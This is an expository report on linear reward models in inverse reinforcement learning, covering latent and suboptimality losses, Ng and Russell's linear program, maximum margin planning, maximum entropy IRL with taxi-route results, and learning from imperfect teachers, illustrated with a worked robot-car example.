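# Linear rewards and feature differences in inverse reinforcement learning and interactive learning

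## What does the weighted difference between two actions' features measure?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from how they behave. Interactive learning is a looser family of methods in which a person teaches a system while it works, for instance by demonstrating a task or correcting a mistake. Many methods in both fields assume that the person scores each possible action by multiplying each of a few measurable properties by a weight and adding up the results. The system can also measure these properties, but it does not know the weights.

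Under that assumption, the system's error is the difference between the properties of the action the person would have chosen and those of the action the system chose, multiplied by the person's weights. This measures how much value the system's choice lost, on the person's own scale. The system can calculate the difference but doesn't know the weights, so it has to reduce a loss that it never observes.

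The usual reason for accepting this handicap is that people find it hard to state their weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off a safe following distance against speed, keeps away from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Both authors could drive, but they did not believe they could write down exact weights for "driving well", which is much harder than showing someone how to drive.

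### States, actions, rewards and features

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A state, s, is the situation the system is in, and an action, a, is something it can do there. A policy, π, is a rule that assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each available action. The reward is a number for how good an action is in a state at that moment, and the value of a policy is the expected total reward from following it over time.

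That total usually gives less weight to later rewards. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and at γ = 1 all future rewards matter equally (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026, *Principles of Robot Autonomy*).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and an algorithm finds a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from behavior. The teacher is the person whose preferences count, and the learner is the system that tries to act on them.

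A feature map, φ(s,a), describes action a in state s by a list of numbers, such as the distance to a door. Abbeel and Ng's driving features include whether the car has just collided with another and whether it is in the middle lane. The teacher's true weights, w∗, are a list of the same length. To get the reward, w∗ᵀφ(s,a), we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. Whether a weighted sum can express what a teacher wants depends on the features and the teacher, but we assume for now that it does so exactly.

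### The latent loss

Let a∗ be the best available action by the teacher's weights, and let a be the action the learner takes. The latent loss is

w∗ᵀ(φ(s,a∗) − φ(s,a)).

The bracket is the feature difference. Since a∗ is the best action, the loss can never be negative.

Only part of the expression is latent (hidden). After the teacher's demonstration or correction, the learner can compute the features of both actions, but it does not observe w∗ or the size of its own error. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) makes this explicit for search engines and recommenders, where a user's clicks show that one result was better than another, but the algorithm never observes a numerical value for either.

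Researchers can calculate the latent loss when they build the teacher themselves. Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) did this in *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, using a simulated robot car that followed set routes through houses. Their teachers were programs with known weights, including one designed to keep the car away from doors. Experimenters can't calculate this loss for a human teacher, so they have to judge progress by other signs.

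### A robot car with two features

In a simplified version of that task, a car chooses between paths with two features: closeness to doors and deviation from the planned route. The teacher dislikes both, but dislikes closeness to doors three times as much, so w∗ = (−3, −1). The learner's current estimate of the weights, ŵ, is (−1, −2). Its signs are correct, but it wrongly penalizes deviation more than closeness to doors.

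| Path | Closeness to doors | Deviation from route | Value by w∗ | Value by ŵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| Teacher's | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.1 | −1.2 |

The learner prefers the path close to the doors, which scores −1.0 under its own weights, to the teacher's path, which scores −1.2. Under the teacher's weights, the learner's path scores −2.5 and the teacher's path scores −1.1, so the latent loss is 1.4. The teacher's path is 0.6 lower on doors and 0.4 higher on deviation, so the weighted feature difference gives the same loss, (−3)(−0.6) + (−1)(0.4) = 1.4. The learner's path loses 1.8 by passing closer to the doors and gains 0.4 by deviating less.

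The learner can compute a different gap using its own weights, ŵ. Under these weights, the teacher's path scores 0.2 lower than the best path. This gap is the suboptimality loss, ŵᵀ(φ(s,a) − φ(s,a∗)), which measures how poorly the current estimate explains the teacher's choice. It cannot be negative either, because the learner always picks the path that scores highest under ŵ. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) credits the loss to Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2018).

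A small suboptimality loss does not imply a small latent loss. If the learner's weights are shrunk to (−0.01, −0.02), it still picks the wrong path, but its suboptimality loss falls from 0.2 to 0.002 while the latent loss stays at 1.4. In the limit, as *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya, 2025) observes, an estimate of all zeros has no suboptimality loss, because every action then looks equally good.

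Adding the two losses gives (ŵ − w∗)ᵀ(φ(s,a) − φ(s,a∗)), the error in the weights times the difference in the features. For the car, this is (2)(0.6) + (−1)(−0.4) = 1.6, which matches 1.4 + 0.2. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, points out that a bound on either loss alone gives no bound on the other. Because neither loss can be negative, a bound on the sum limits both, which is why many proofs bound the sum.

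### Many rounds, and teachers who make mistakes

Regret is the sum of the latent losses over all rounds of learning. If the car made the same mistake in each of ten rounds, its regret would be 14. Some authors, including Shivaswamy and Joachims, divide by the number of rounds and report the average, which here is 1.4.

The expression also has other names in online inverse linear optimization, where a learner watches someone repeatedly choose the best option from a changing set. Each option is already a list of numbers, so it serves as its own feature list. Sakaue, Bao and Tsuchiya call the loss in one round the estimate loss, and Kitaoka calls the running total the cumulative decision regret.

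All of this assumes that the teacher chose the best available action, but real teachers make mistakes. Suppose the car's teacher had overlooked a third path with features (0.1, 0.5) and a value of −0.8. The learner's path is 1.4 worse than the teacher's but 1.7 worse than the best one, and the difference of 0.3 is the teacher's shortfall. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) measures regret against the actions the learner observed and totals the teacher's shortfall separately. A gap measured against a fallible teacher can be negative, and a learner that found the overlooked path would have a gap of −0.3. The latent loss itself always compares the learner with the best action.

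### Rewards and costs

Some papers use rewards, which the learner should maximize, and others use costs, which it should minimize. Flipping the sign of every weight turns rewards into costs, and reversing the subtraction then keeps the loss the same. The car's teacher has reward weights (−3, −1), so its cost weights are (3, 1). The learner's features minus the teacher's are (0.6, −0.4), so the loss is (3)(0.6) + (1)(−0.4) = 1.4, the same as with rewards.

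Switching between costs and rewards reverses both the order of subtraction and whether the learner minimizes or maximizes, so changing only one gives the loss the wrong sign. Schmittle and colleagues first define the teacher's function as a cost for the learner to minimize, and later use the same symbol for a utility to maximize. The latent loss in their experiments subtracts the features in the order that suits costs, although their learner picks the path with the highest weighted sum. With the car's reward weights, that order would give a loss of −1.4. The losses they plot fall toward zero in the door-avoiding task, so the error appears to be in the notation, not the code. To catch such errors, one can check that the loss is not negative when the teacher's action is the best one.

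The sign of a weight also depends on how the designer measures the feature. A teacher who dislikes doors puts a negative reward weight on closeness to doors but a positive one on distance from them, the feature Schmittle and colleagues used. From here on, a higher weighted sum is better.

### What follows from the form

If two actions have the same features, the latent loss is zero, however different the actions look. For example, if the features measure how closely a path passes a door but not on which side, the loss between two paths that differ only in side is zero. If the teacher cares about the side, the feature map is incomplete and the loss does not reflect that preference.

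The loss can also be zero when the features differ, because the weights determine how much of one feature makes up for a given amount of another. A path with features (0.1, 0.8) scores −1.1 under the teacher's weights, the same as the teacher's own path. It is 0.1 better on doors and 0.3 worse on deviation, but the teacher weights doors three times as heavily, so the differences cancel and the teacher is indifferent between the two paths.

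Anything that both actions share cancels in the subtraction. Adding 10 to every reward gives the two paths scores of 7.5 and 8.9, which still differ by 1.4. A feature that no action can change in the current state, such as the time of day, also cancels, so it doesn't affect this choice even if its weight is large. As a result, a learner cannot accurately infer parts of the weights that never affect which action is best, as Oki and Sakaue (2026) note in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*. They take this as a reason to judge a learner by its regret rather than by how closely ŵ matches w∗.

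Multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the loss by the same number and doesn't change which action is best. Doubling the teacher's weights to (−6, −2) raises the loss from the car's mistake to 2.8, but the ranking of the paths stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states more generally that multiplying a reward by a positive number preserves the set of optimal policies. Oki and Sakaue therefore consider only the direction of the weights worth estimating and let the analyst choose their length. Abbeel and Ng limit the length by assuming that the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Dividing the car's weights by 4 meets that condition and reduces the loss from 1.4 to 0.35.

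So a latent loss has no natural unit. For example, Schmittle and colleagues' programmed teachers step in whenever the latent loss exceeds 1.0. A teacher with weights (−3, −1) would compute a loss of 1.4 and correct the car. A teacher with weights (−1.5, −0.5) ranks all paths in the same order, but would compute a loss of 0.7 and not correct it. Comparing one person's loss of 1.4 with another's loss of 0.7 also means little unless something outside the formula puts the two on a common scale.

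### Why not just count wrong actions?

An alternative to the weighted difference is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 if the learner picks the teacher's action and 1 otherwise. Its advantage is that the learner can compute it. Kitaoka measures both regret and the number of mistakes under this loss. A limit on the number of mistakes also limits the regret, provided that the regret from each mistake is bounded.

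A 0-1 loss doesn't measure how much a mistake matters. Take a path with features (0.2, 0.6), which is as clear of the doors as the teacher's and only slightly further off the route. It scores −1.2, a latent loss of 0.1, which is a fourteenth of the loss on the path that hugs the doors. A 0-1 loss counts each of these paths as one mistake, and does the same for the path at (0.1, 0.8), to which the teacher has no objection. Schmittle and colleagues' car chooses among 64 candidate paths at each step, and a 0-1 loss would treat 63 of them as equally bad, including any near-copies of the right one. Shivaswamy and Joachims make the same contrast with the perceptron, a classic learning algorithm. Its standard analysis bounds the number of mistakes, while theirs bounds a regret that reflects "a graded notion of utility".

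The graded measure better describes what the teacher cares about, at least if the linear assumption holds, but the learner cannot observe it.

### From one action to a whole policy

A car driving through a house makes a long series of choices, and each one affects where it will be for the next. To compare whole policies, Abbeel and Ng add up the features before applying the weights. The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are the discounted sums of the features that the policy can expect to collect:

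μ(π) = E[φ(s₀,a₀) + γφ(s₁,a₁) + γ²φ(s₂,a₂) + …].

E stands for the average over whatever is random, such as the starting point or a slipping wheel. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum, and the value of the policy is simply w∗ᵀμ(π). The gap between teacher and learner is then

w∗ᵀ(μ(teacher) − μ(learner)),

the same expression as before, with totals in place of single actions. It divides in the same way, too. An observer can estimate both feature expectations by watching, while the weights stay hidden. Abbeel and Ng stress that under a linear reward the feature expectations completely determine a policy's value. Two drivers who turn differently at every corner are equally good if their totals match.

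If the car faced the same two paths forever, with γ = 0.9, each feature's discounted total would be ten times its single-step value. The learner's totals would be (8, 1) and the teacher's (2, 5), and the gap would be 14.

Usually the situation does change, and then comparing single steps can mislead. Suppose the path that stays away from the doors leads into a corridor lined with doors, where the next step has features (0.9, 0). The path close to the doors leads into an open room, where the next step has features (0, 0). Over two steps with γ = 0.9, the first route is worth −1.1 − 0.9 × 2.7 = −3.53 and the second is worth −2.5. A teacher who looks ahead would now take the second route, even though its first step is worth 1.4 less. The second route is better whenever γ is above about 0.52.

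The single-action formula is therefore safe when each round is independent, as with separate search queries. Otherwise, the "action" has to be long enough to include the consequences that matter. Schmittle and colleagues use one-meter paths as actions and add up the features along each path, which accounts for a door half a meter ahead but not the corridor after it.

Gammelli and colleagues mention a distance that counts the states in which two policies choose different actions. This count treats a room the car never enters as equal in importance to the hallway it uses all day. Feature expectations instead weight each state by how often and how soon the policy reaches it.

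A proof sketch in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) concludes that scaling the reward by a positive constant, or shifting it by any constant, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The scaling result carries over from the single-action case, but the shift result needs a condition. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) requires all possible trajectories from a given state to have the same length. Tasks that never end satisfy this condition, as do tasks with a fixed number of steps.

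Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy in a task that ends on arrival. Suppose a car receives a reward of −1.1 per step until it reaches its goal, with no discounting. A five-step trip totals −5.5 and a twenty-step trip totals −22, so the shorter trip is better. If 3 is added to every reward, each step earns 1.9. The short trip then totals 9.5 and the long one 38, so the best policy is to delay arrival.

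## Which weights can explain what a teacher did?

A learner that knew the teacher's weights could work out the best action in every state, but in practice it sees the actions and has to infer the weights. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave this problem its standard form. The learner knows the states, the actions, how likely each action is to lead to each next state, and the discount factor. It also knows the teacher's policy or has a record of some of the teacher's trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. It has to find a reward that makes the teacher's behavior optimal.

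Ng and Russell preferred learning the reward to copying the policy because they considered the reward "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the example of a change in how noisily the system moves, which can make a copied policy unusable but leaves the reward unchanged. This argument only works if the learner has found a reward close to the teacher's, but very different rewards can fit the same behavior.

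### Each choice rules out some weights

Suppose the robot car from the earlier example has a third path available, a long detour that keeps well away from the doors.

| Path | Closeness to doors | Deviation from route | Value by w∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | 0.2 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Past the doors | 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.5 |
| Detour | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1.2 |

The teacher takes the best path. For an estimate ŵ to explain this choice, the teacher's path must score at least as high under ŵ as every alternative a:

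ŵᵀ(φ(s,a∗) − φ(s,a)) ≥ 0.

Only the weights are unknown. With two features, each possible pair of weights is a point on a plane, and the pairs that satisfy one such inequality fill the half of the plane on one side of a line through the origin. With more features, the weights are points in a higher-dimensional space, and those that satisfy one inequality fill a half-space.

The path past the doors gives a feature difference of (−0.6, 0.4). Among weights that penalize both features, the inequality allows only those that penalize doors at least two-thirds as heavily as deviation. This excludes the learner's old estimate of (−1, −2), which penalizes doors only half as heavily as deviation. The detour gives a difference of (0.1, −0.4), which limits the door penalty to at most four times the deviation penalty. Together, the two inequalities also rule out a positive weight on either feature. The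 remaining weights form a wedge with its tip at the origin, in which the ratio of the door weight to the deviation weight lies between 2/3 and 4. This wedge is a cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of any weights in it. It contains exactly those weights whose suboptimality loss is zero in every observed round.

The teacher's true ratio is 3, but a ratio of 1 fits the observed choice equally well. Suppose the learner uses the weights (−1, −1) to choose between a path with features (0.3, 0.2) and one with features (0.1, 0.6). It takes the first, which scores −0.5 against −0.7. Under the teacher's weights, the paths score −1.1 and −0.9, so the learner has a latent loss of 0.2 even though its weights explain everything the teacher has done so far. If the learner had seen the teacher make this choice, it could have ruled out every ratio below 2. Demonstrations narrow the cone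 only when they include trade-offs where some of the remaining weights would lead to a different choice.

Weights of zero fit any behavior, so no number of demonstrations removes the tip of the cone. Requiring the teacher's action to be strictly better than the rest excludes zero, but it still allows weights arbitrarily close to zero, as Vaidyanath points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a walk-through of Ng and Russell's paper. This requirement also gives no reason to prefer a ratio of 3 to a ratio of 1.

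### Ng and Russell's linear program

The car's choices were single steps. When an action also affects later states, the learner has to compare long-run values, and the inequalities take a little more work to derive.

A robot can move between two rooms, A and B, or stay where it is. The teacher always goes to B and stays there. The reward depends only on the room, and the discount factor is 0.9. Staying in B forever is worth r_B/(1 − 0.9) = 10r_B. Starting in A and then moving to B is worth r_A + 0.9 × 10r_B = r_A + 9r_B. The teacher's policy is optimal if starting in B is worth at least as much as starting in A, which means 10r_B ≥ r_A + 9r_B. This simplifies to r_B ≥ r_A, which is all we can infer about the rewards from the teacher's behavior.

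Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive the general version in the same way. Let r be the list of rewards for all states, P∗ the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the teacher's action, and P_a the same table for another action a. The values v of the teacher's policy satisfy v = r + γP∗v, and solving for v gives v = (I − γP∗)⁻¹r, where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when the teacher's action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as any other action would:

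(P∗ − P_a)(I − γP∗)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every other action a, in every state.

The learner knows every coefficient of r, so each inequality again restricts r to a half-space whose boundary passes through the origin. Any constant reward satisfies all of the inequalities, as r_A = r_B does in the two-room example.

To choose one reward from the cone, Ng and Russell looked for the one that best separates the teacher's policy from other policies. Let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and following the teacher's policy from then on. Fischer (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gives their objective as maximizing

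Σₛ [Q(s, teacher's action) − Q(s, best other action)] − λ Σₛ |r(s)|,

subject to the inequalities above and a limit R_max on the size of each reward. The first sum is the margin, meaning how much a single departure from the policy would cost, added up over all states. Without the limit, the margin could grow forever by scaling up the rewards. The λ term penalizes large rewards and favors solutions in which most states have a reward of zero, which Ng and Russell regarded as simpler.

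For the two rooms with R_max = 1, the objective is 1.8(r_B − r_A) − λ(|r_A| + |r_B|). If λ is below 1.8, the best solution is r_A = −1 and r_B = 1. If λ is above 1.8, the penalty outweighs the margin and both rewards are zero. Larger problems also have such a threshold, and Fischer describes a value of λ just below it as the natural choice because it gives the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere. But the −1 for room A comes from the objective, and the teacher may not mind A and simply like B more.

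This is a linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly and reliably. Juneja (2020), a student reviewing the paper, wondered how the problem could be linear when its objective contains a maximum inside a sum. Zhu and colleagues explain the standard method, which is to add one variable per state to represent the smallest gap.

### Why a weighted sum?

So far, the learner has chosen a separate reward for every state, which is impossible when a state is a position on a continuous map. Searching over all possible reward functions would then require the calculus of variations, a branch of mathematics that optimizes over whole functions. Juneja reports that Ng and Russell considered this algorithmically problematic. They therefore wrote the reward as a weighted sum of known "basis functions", which are features of the state:

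R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

With a linear reward, the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of its feature expectations, so the inequalities remain linear in the weights and can still be solved with linear programming. These are good reasons for a programmer to choose a linear form, but they aren't evidence that people weigh things this way.

Under this restriction, there may be no weights, other than zero, that make the teacher's policy optimal. Ng and Russell therefore allowed violations but penalized them. In Fischer's account, a positive gap x between the teacher's action and an alternative adds x to the objective, while a negative gap subtracts twice its size. The factor of two was a rule of thumb. Because a continuous space has infinitely many states, Ng and Russell's program checks only a finite sample. It also keeps each weight between −1 and 1.

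Their last algorithm needs only recorded trajectories. It estimates the teacher's feature expectations from these trajectories, and also estimates those of a randomly chosen policy, which serves as the first comparison policy. It then finds weights that put the teacher as far ahead of the comparison policies as possible, computes the best policy under those weights, adds it to the comparison policies, and repeats. *Learning From Observing Behavior* (Parr, 2024) calls this algorithm a not very practical but "still important first step". Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning later used a similar loop.

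The version with known policies works on small problems. Zhu and colleagues tested it on a 16 × 16 grid where each move had a 10 percent chance of going in a random direction. Given the complete optimal policy, the program took 1.65 seconds to find a reward whose cosine similarity with the true one was 0.85 (1 means the same direction, and a random reward would score about 0). The best action under the recovered reward matched the teacher's in 94 percent of states. The constraints force the teacher's action to be optimal in every state, so the other 6 percent are presumably ties, which the inequalities permit. Even with complete information about behavior and no mistakes, the program recovered a reward that was similar to the true one but not the same.

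### Mistakes can exclude the true weights

All these inequalities assume that the teacher's choices are correct. Suppose the car's teacher is distracted in a later round and takes the path past the doors, with features (0.8, 0.1), when a path with features (0.2, 0.6) was available. This is a clear mistake, because under the true weights the chosen path scores −2.5 and the other scores −1.2. A learner that trusts the choice will conclude that the ratio of the door weight to the deviation weight is at most 5/6. The earlier round put the ratio at 2/3 or more, so the remaining cone is narrow and looks like a precise estimate, but it excludes the true ratio of 3.

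If the better path had been at (0.2, 0.4), the mistake would have implied a ratio of at most 1/2. That contradicts the earlier round, so only the zero vector would satisfy both. Zhu and colleagues warn of the same problem when a teacher pursues one goal after another. In their example, a snake on a grid chases a reward that reappears elsewhere as soon as the snake reaches it. No single reward function explains the whole chase, so the program is likely to return zero everywhere. They avoid this by cutting the recording wherever the goal changes and fitting a separate reward function to each piece, although in their test they told the program where to cut.

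### A larger margin for paths that differ more

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, kept the idea of a margin but made its size depend on the alternative. A path that is nearly the same as the teacher's needs to score only slightly lower. A path through a different part of the map has to score much lower. If L(path) measures how much a path differs from the teacher's, each demonstration i gives the constraints

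ŵᵀφ(teacher's path) ≥ ŵᵀφ(path) + L(path) − ζᵢ for every path.

Here φ(path) is the sum of the features along a path, and ζᵢ, which cannot be negative, is a slack variable that lets a demonstration fall short of its margin. The learner then minimizes

(1/N) Σᵢ ζᵢ + (λ/2)‖ŵ‖²,

where N is the number of demonstrations and ‖ŵ‖ is the length of the weight vector. Fischer writes this with costs, so the signs there are reversed. The second term is necessary because the learner could otherwise meet any margin by multiplying all the weights by a large number. Zero weights no longer count as a perfect explanation, since they give every path the same score and meet none of the margins.

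For the car, suppose the path past the doors shares no ground with the teacher's path, so L = 1, while the detour follows it for most of the way, so L = 0.2. The shortest weights that meet both margins without slack are (−2.4, −1.1), a ratio of about 2.2. If both alternatives had the same margin of 1, the weights would be (−4, −3.5), a ratio of about 1.1. In the later choice between (0.3, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.6), the weights (−2.4, −1.1) give the better path the higher reward, and (−4, −3.5) don't. Using L helps here, but L describes how paths overlap on a map, which may have little to do with how much the teacher cares about the difference, so in another example it could easily lead to the worse choice.

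The learner doesn't have to list every path. At each step, an ordinary route planner finds the path with the highest ŵᵀφ(path) + L(path), the one that most threatens the teacher's. The learner then moves its weights in the direction

φ(teacher's path) − φ(threatening path)

and shrinks them slightly because of the λ term. This is the feature difference again, now used as an instruction for changing the weights.

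Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that often no reward makes the observed behavior both optimal and much better than every alternative. This happens when people behave imperfectly, or when the planner's map leaves out something they respond to. Slack variables keep the problem solvable in such cases, but they don't fully answer the objection. The car's true weights give the chosen path the same score as another path, with features (0.1, 0.8). If that other path runs through different rooms, the true weights fall short of the required margin by L. The method can therefore select wrong weights over the right ones, even when the teacher made no mistake.

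### Probabilities in place of inequalities

Ziebart and colleagues dropped the requirement that the teacher's path be the best. They assumed the teacher usually takes good paths, and looked for a probability distribution over all possible paths.

They began by requiring the model to match the teacher's average features. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), a companion paper by the same four authors, explains this with a driver who covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model of that driver should, on average, use the same amounts for the same trips. But a model could do this by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it drives in circles for 136 miles. To avoid such solutions, the authors chose the probabilities with the highest entropy, meaning those spread as evenly as the matching requirement allows. The result has a simple formula:

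P(path) = exp(ŵᵀφ(path)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of exp(ŵᵀφ(path)) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with the same score are equally likely, and each extra point of score makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The learner then looks for the weights that give the observed paths the highest probability. The direction in which the logarithm of that probability rises fastest (its gradient) is

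(teacher's average features) − Σ P(path) φ(path).

The gradient is the teacher's feature expectations minus the model's. Maximum margin planning compares the teacher's path with one strong competing path, while this method compares it with an average over all paths. Under the car's old weight estimate of (−1, −2), the model gives the teacher's path a probability of 37 percent, the path past the doors 45 percent, and the detour 18 percent. The model's average features are (0.45, 0.39), and the teacher's are (0.2, 0.5). The gradient is therefore (−0.25, 0.11), so the learner penalizes doors more and deviation less, as it should.

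The search stops when the averages match. The model then does as well as the teacher, measured by the teacher's own weights, even if the data could never reveal them, as Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey stress in an extended abstract with the same title.

The formula also changes what the size of the weights means. When only the choice of best path matters, (−3, −1) and (−30, −10) are equivalent. In the probability model, a teacher with weights (−3, −1) takes the best path 46 percent of the time and the detour 42 percent. With (−30, −10), the figures are 73 and 27 percent. The size of the weights therefore measures how consistently the teacher picks the better path, and a teacher with zero weights chooses at random. If the car's teacher took the best path every time, the estimated weights would grow without limit, so a penalty on their size is still useful.

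When actions have uncertain results, the exact calculation is usually intractable, so Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that multiplies the exponential of a path's reward by the probability of its random outcomes. This gives risky actions too much weight. If a safe action has a reward of −2 and a risky one has a reward of either 0 or −4 with equal chance, their expected rewards are equal, but the risky action gets a weight of 0.5 × (e⁰ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.51 and the safe one only e⁻² ≈ 0.14. The model would thus predict that the teacher chooses the risky action almost four times as often as the safe one. The problem does not arise on a road map, where turning left reliably leads to the road on the left.

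### What taxi drivers' routes revealed

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS devices recorded more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving over 12 weeks. The researchers fitted these traces to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 percent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and 7,403 for testing.

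Each route had 22 features, which counted the miles on each type of road, at each speed level and with each number of lanes, and the turns of each kind. The model had to predict the route of a trip from its start and end. The baselines were maximum margin planning, the fastest route by expected travel time, and a model that assigns probabilities to the action at each intersection instead of to whole routes.

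| Method | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips with at least 90% of distance correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The action-based model can assign different probabilities to equally good routes. Suppose there are three such routes, one of which branches off at the start, while the other two share a road before they split. The action-based model divides probability at each intersection, so it gives the first route 50 percent and the others 25 percent each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. It also gave withheld routes a higher average log probability (−6.85 against −7.91), which makes a typical route nearly three times as likely under it.

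The paper reports that all the improvements were statistically significant, but the gain over the best action-based method is only about one percentage point of distance. The gain over the fastest route is larger, which suggests that the drivers cared about more than time. The best model still missed more than a tenth of the route on almost half of the trips. The study could not check the weights themselves because the drivers' true weights are unknown. It measured how well the weights predict routes, and several sets of weights might predict them equally well.

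The study also fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers. That may be reasonable for professionals in one city, but other drivers differ a great deal. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* describes a survey in which 21 students chose between seven routes for a familiar trip under six conditions, such as rush hour or after snow. No route was the favorite of more than eight students under any condition, and only six students chose the same route under all six conditions. A single set of weights would describe an average driver who may not resemble any of the students. To avoid this, the features would have to include the conditions, and the weights would have to vary from person to person.

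*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a later, much larger use of the approach. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million Google Maps trips to fit a route-preference model with 360 million parameters, and improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

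### Older versions of the same problem

Economists had been inferring weights from choices long before. In the discrete-choice models that McFadden (1973) developed, a person gets a utility of wᵀφ(a) from option a, plus a random term that the researcher cannot see. If the random terms follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, and are independent, the probability of choosing a is

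exp(wᵀφ(a)) / Σ exp(wᵀφ(b)), with the sum over all options b.

This has the same form as the maximum entropy model, with options in place of paths. Rust (1987) extended the approach to people who plan ahead. Rawat and Rust show that models like his lead to nearly the same equations as modern inverse reinforcement learning.

The two fields interpret the randomness differently. In the economic model, the person always takes the best option, and the choice looks random only because the researcher can't see everything the person sees. For example, a taxi driver who leaves the interstate may have seen an accident ahead. In the maximum entropy model, the probabilities are as close to uniform as the feature averages allow. Choice data alone can't settle which account is right, but the answer matters for a learner meant to help, because a driver who took a worse road by mistake would welcome a correction,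 unlike one who had seen an accident.

Researchers in these fields also use the weights for different purposes. Economists often use them to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish consumers' preferences about cars under high taxes on new cars, then simulated lower taxes. Such predictions are especially vulnerable to ambiguity in the weights, because two sets of weights that fit today's choices equally well may predict different choices under a new tax.

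Operations researchers came to the problem from planning. Burton and Toint (1992) looked for the smallest change to an initial guess at road costs that would make the observed routes the shortest ones. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, generalized this to linear programs and showed that, for two common ways of measuring the change, the inverse problem is itself a linear program. The initial guess gives the learner another way to choose within the cone. If the car starts from (−1, −2) and makes the smallest change in straight-line distance that explains the teacher's choice, it reaches about (−1.23, −1.85), on the edge of the cone, where the teacher's path and the path past the doors tie. The method works well if the guess was good, but it chooses the closest weights that fit, and in this case their ratio is still far from the true ratio of 3.

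### Learning from teachers who are known to be imperfect

Instead of choosing one reward, a learner can keep the whole set that fits. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this approach for several teachers, none of whom may be optimal. They assume that the learner knows, for each teacher k, an upper bound εₖ on how far that teacher falls short of the best policy. In this report's notation, each teacher then gives the constraints

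ŵᵀ(μ(teacher k) − μ(π)) ≥ −εₖ for every policy π.

If εₖ is zero, this is the familiar cone. A positive εₖ moves the boundaries outward, so a teacher's mistakes no longer exclude the true weights. Kim and colleagues give each state-action pair its own reward, which amounts to having one feature per pair. They also require the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1, which fixes the scale of the bounds.

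In the car example, how much the learner can infer from a bad choice depends on the bound it assumes on the teacher's shortfall. If we scale the weights so that their sizes add up to 1, the true weights are (−0.75, −0.25). When the distracted teacher chose (0.8, 0.1) over (0.2, 0.6), it took an option worth 0.325 less than the alternative. If the learner knows this shortfall, it can conclude that the ratio of the weights is at most 3, which is tighter than the limit of 4 from the teacher's good choice. If it assumes a bound of 0.5, it gets a limit of 10 and learns nothing new. If it assumes 0.2, it gets a limit of 1.75 and wrongly rules out the true ratio of 3.

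Kim and colleagues prove that, as long as the bounds are correct, adding a teacher never enlarges the set of possible rewards and never removes the true one. The set is certain to shrink if the new teacher spends enough time on actions that no earlier teacher tried, relative to the allowed shortfall. They also show that the truly optimal policy does nearly as well as possible under every reward left in the set if some mixture of the teachers behaves almost optimally and has small bounds. This can also happen when every teacher is poor, if they cover enough different behavior and their bounds are nearly exact. For each reward that would make the optimal policy look bad, some teacher's behavior has to rule that reward out.

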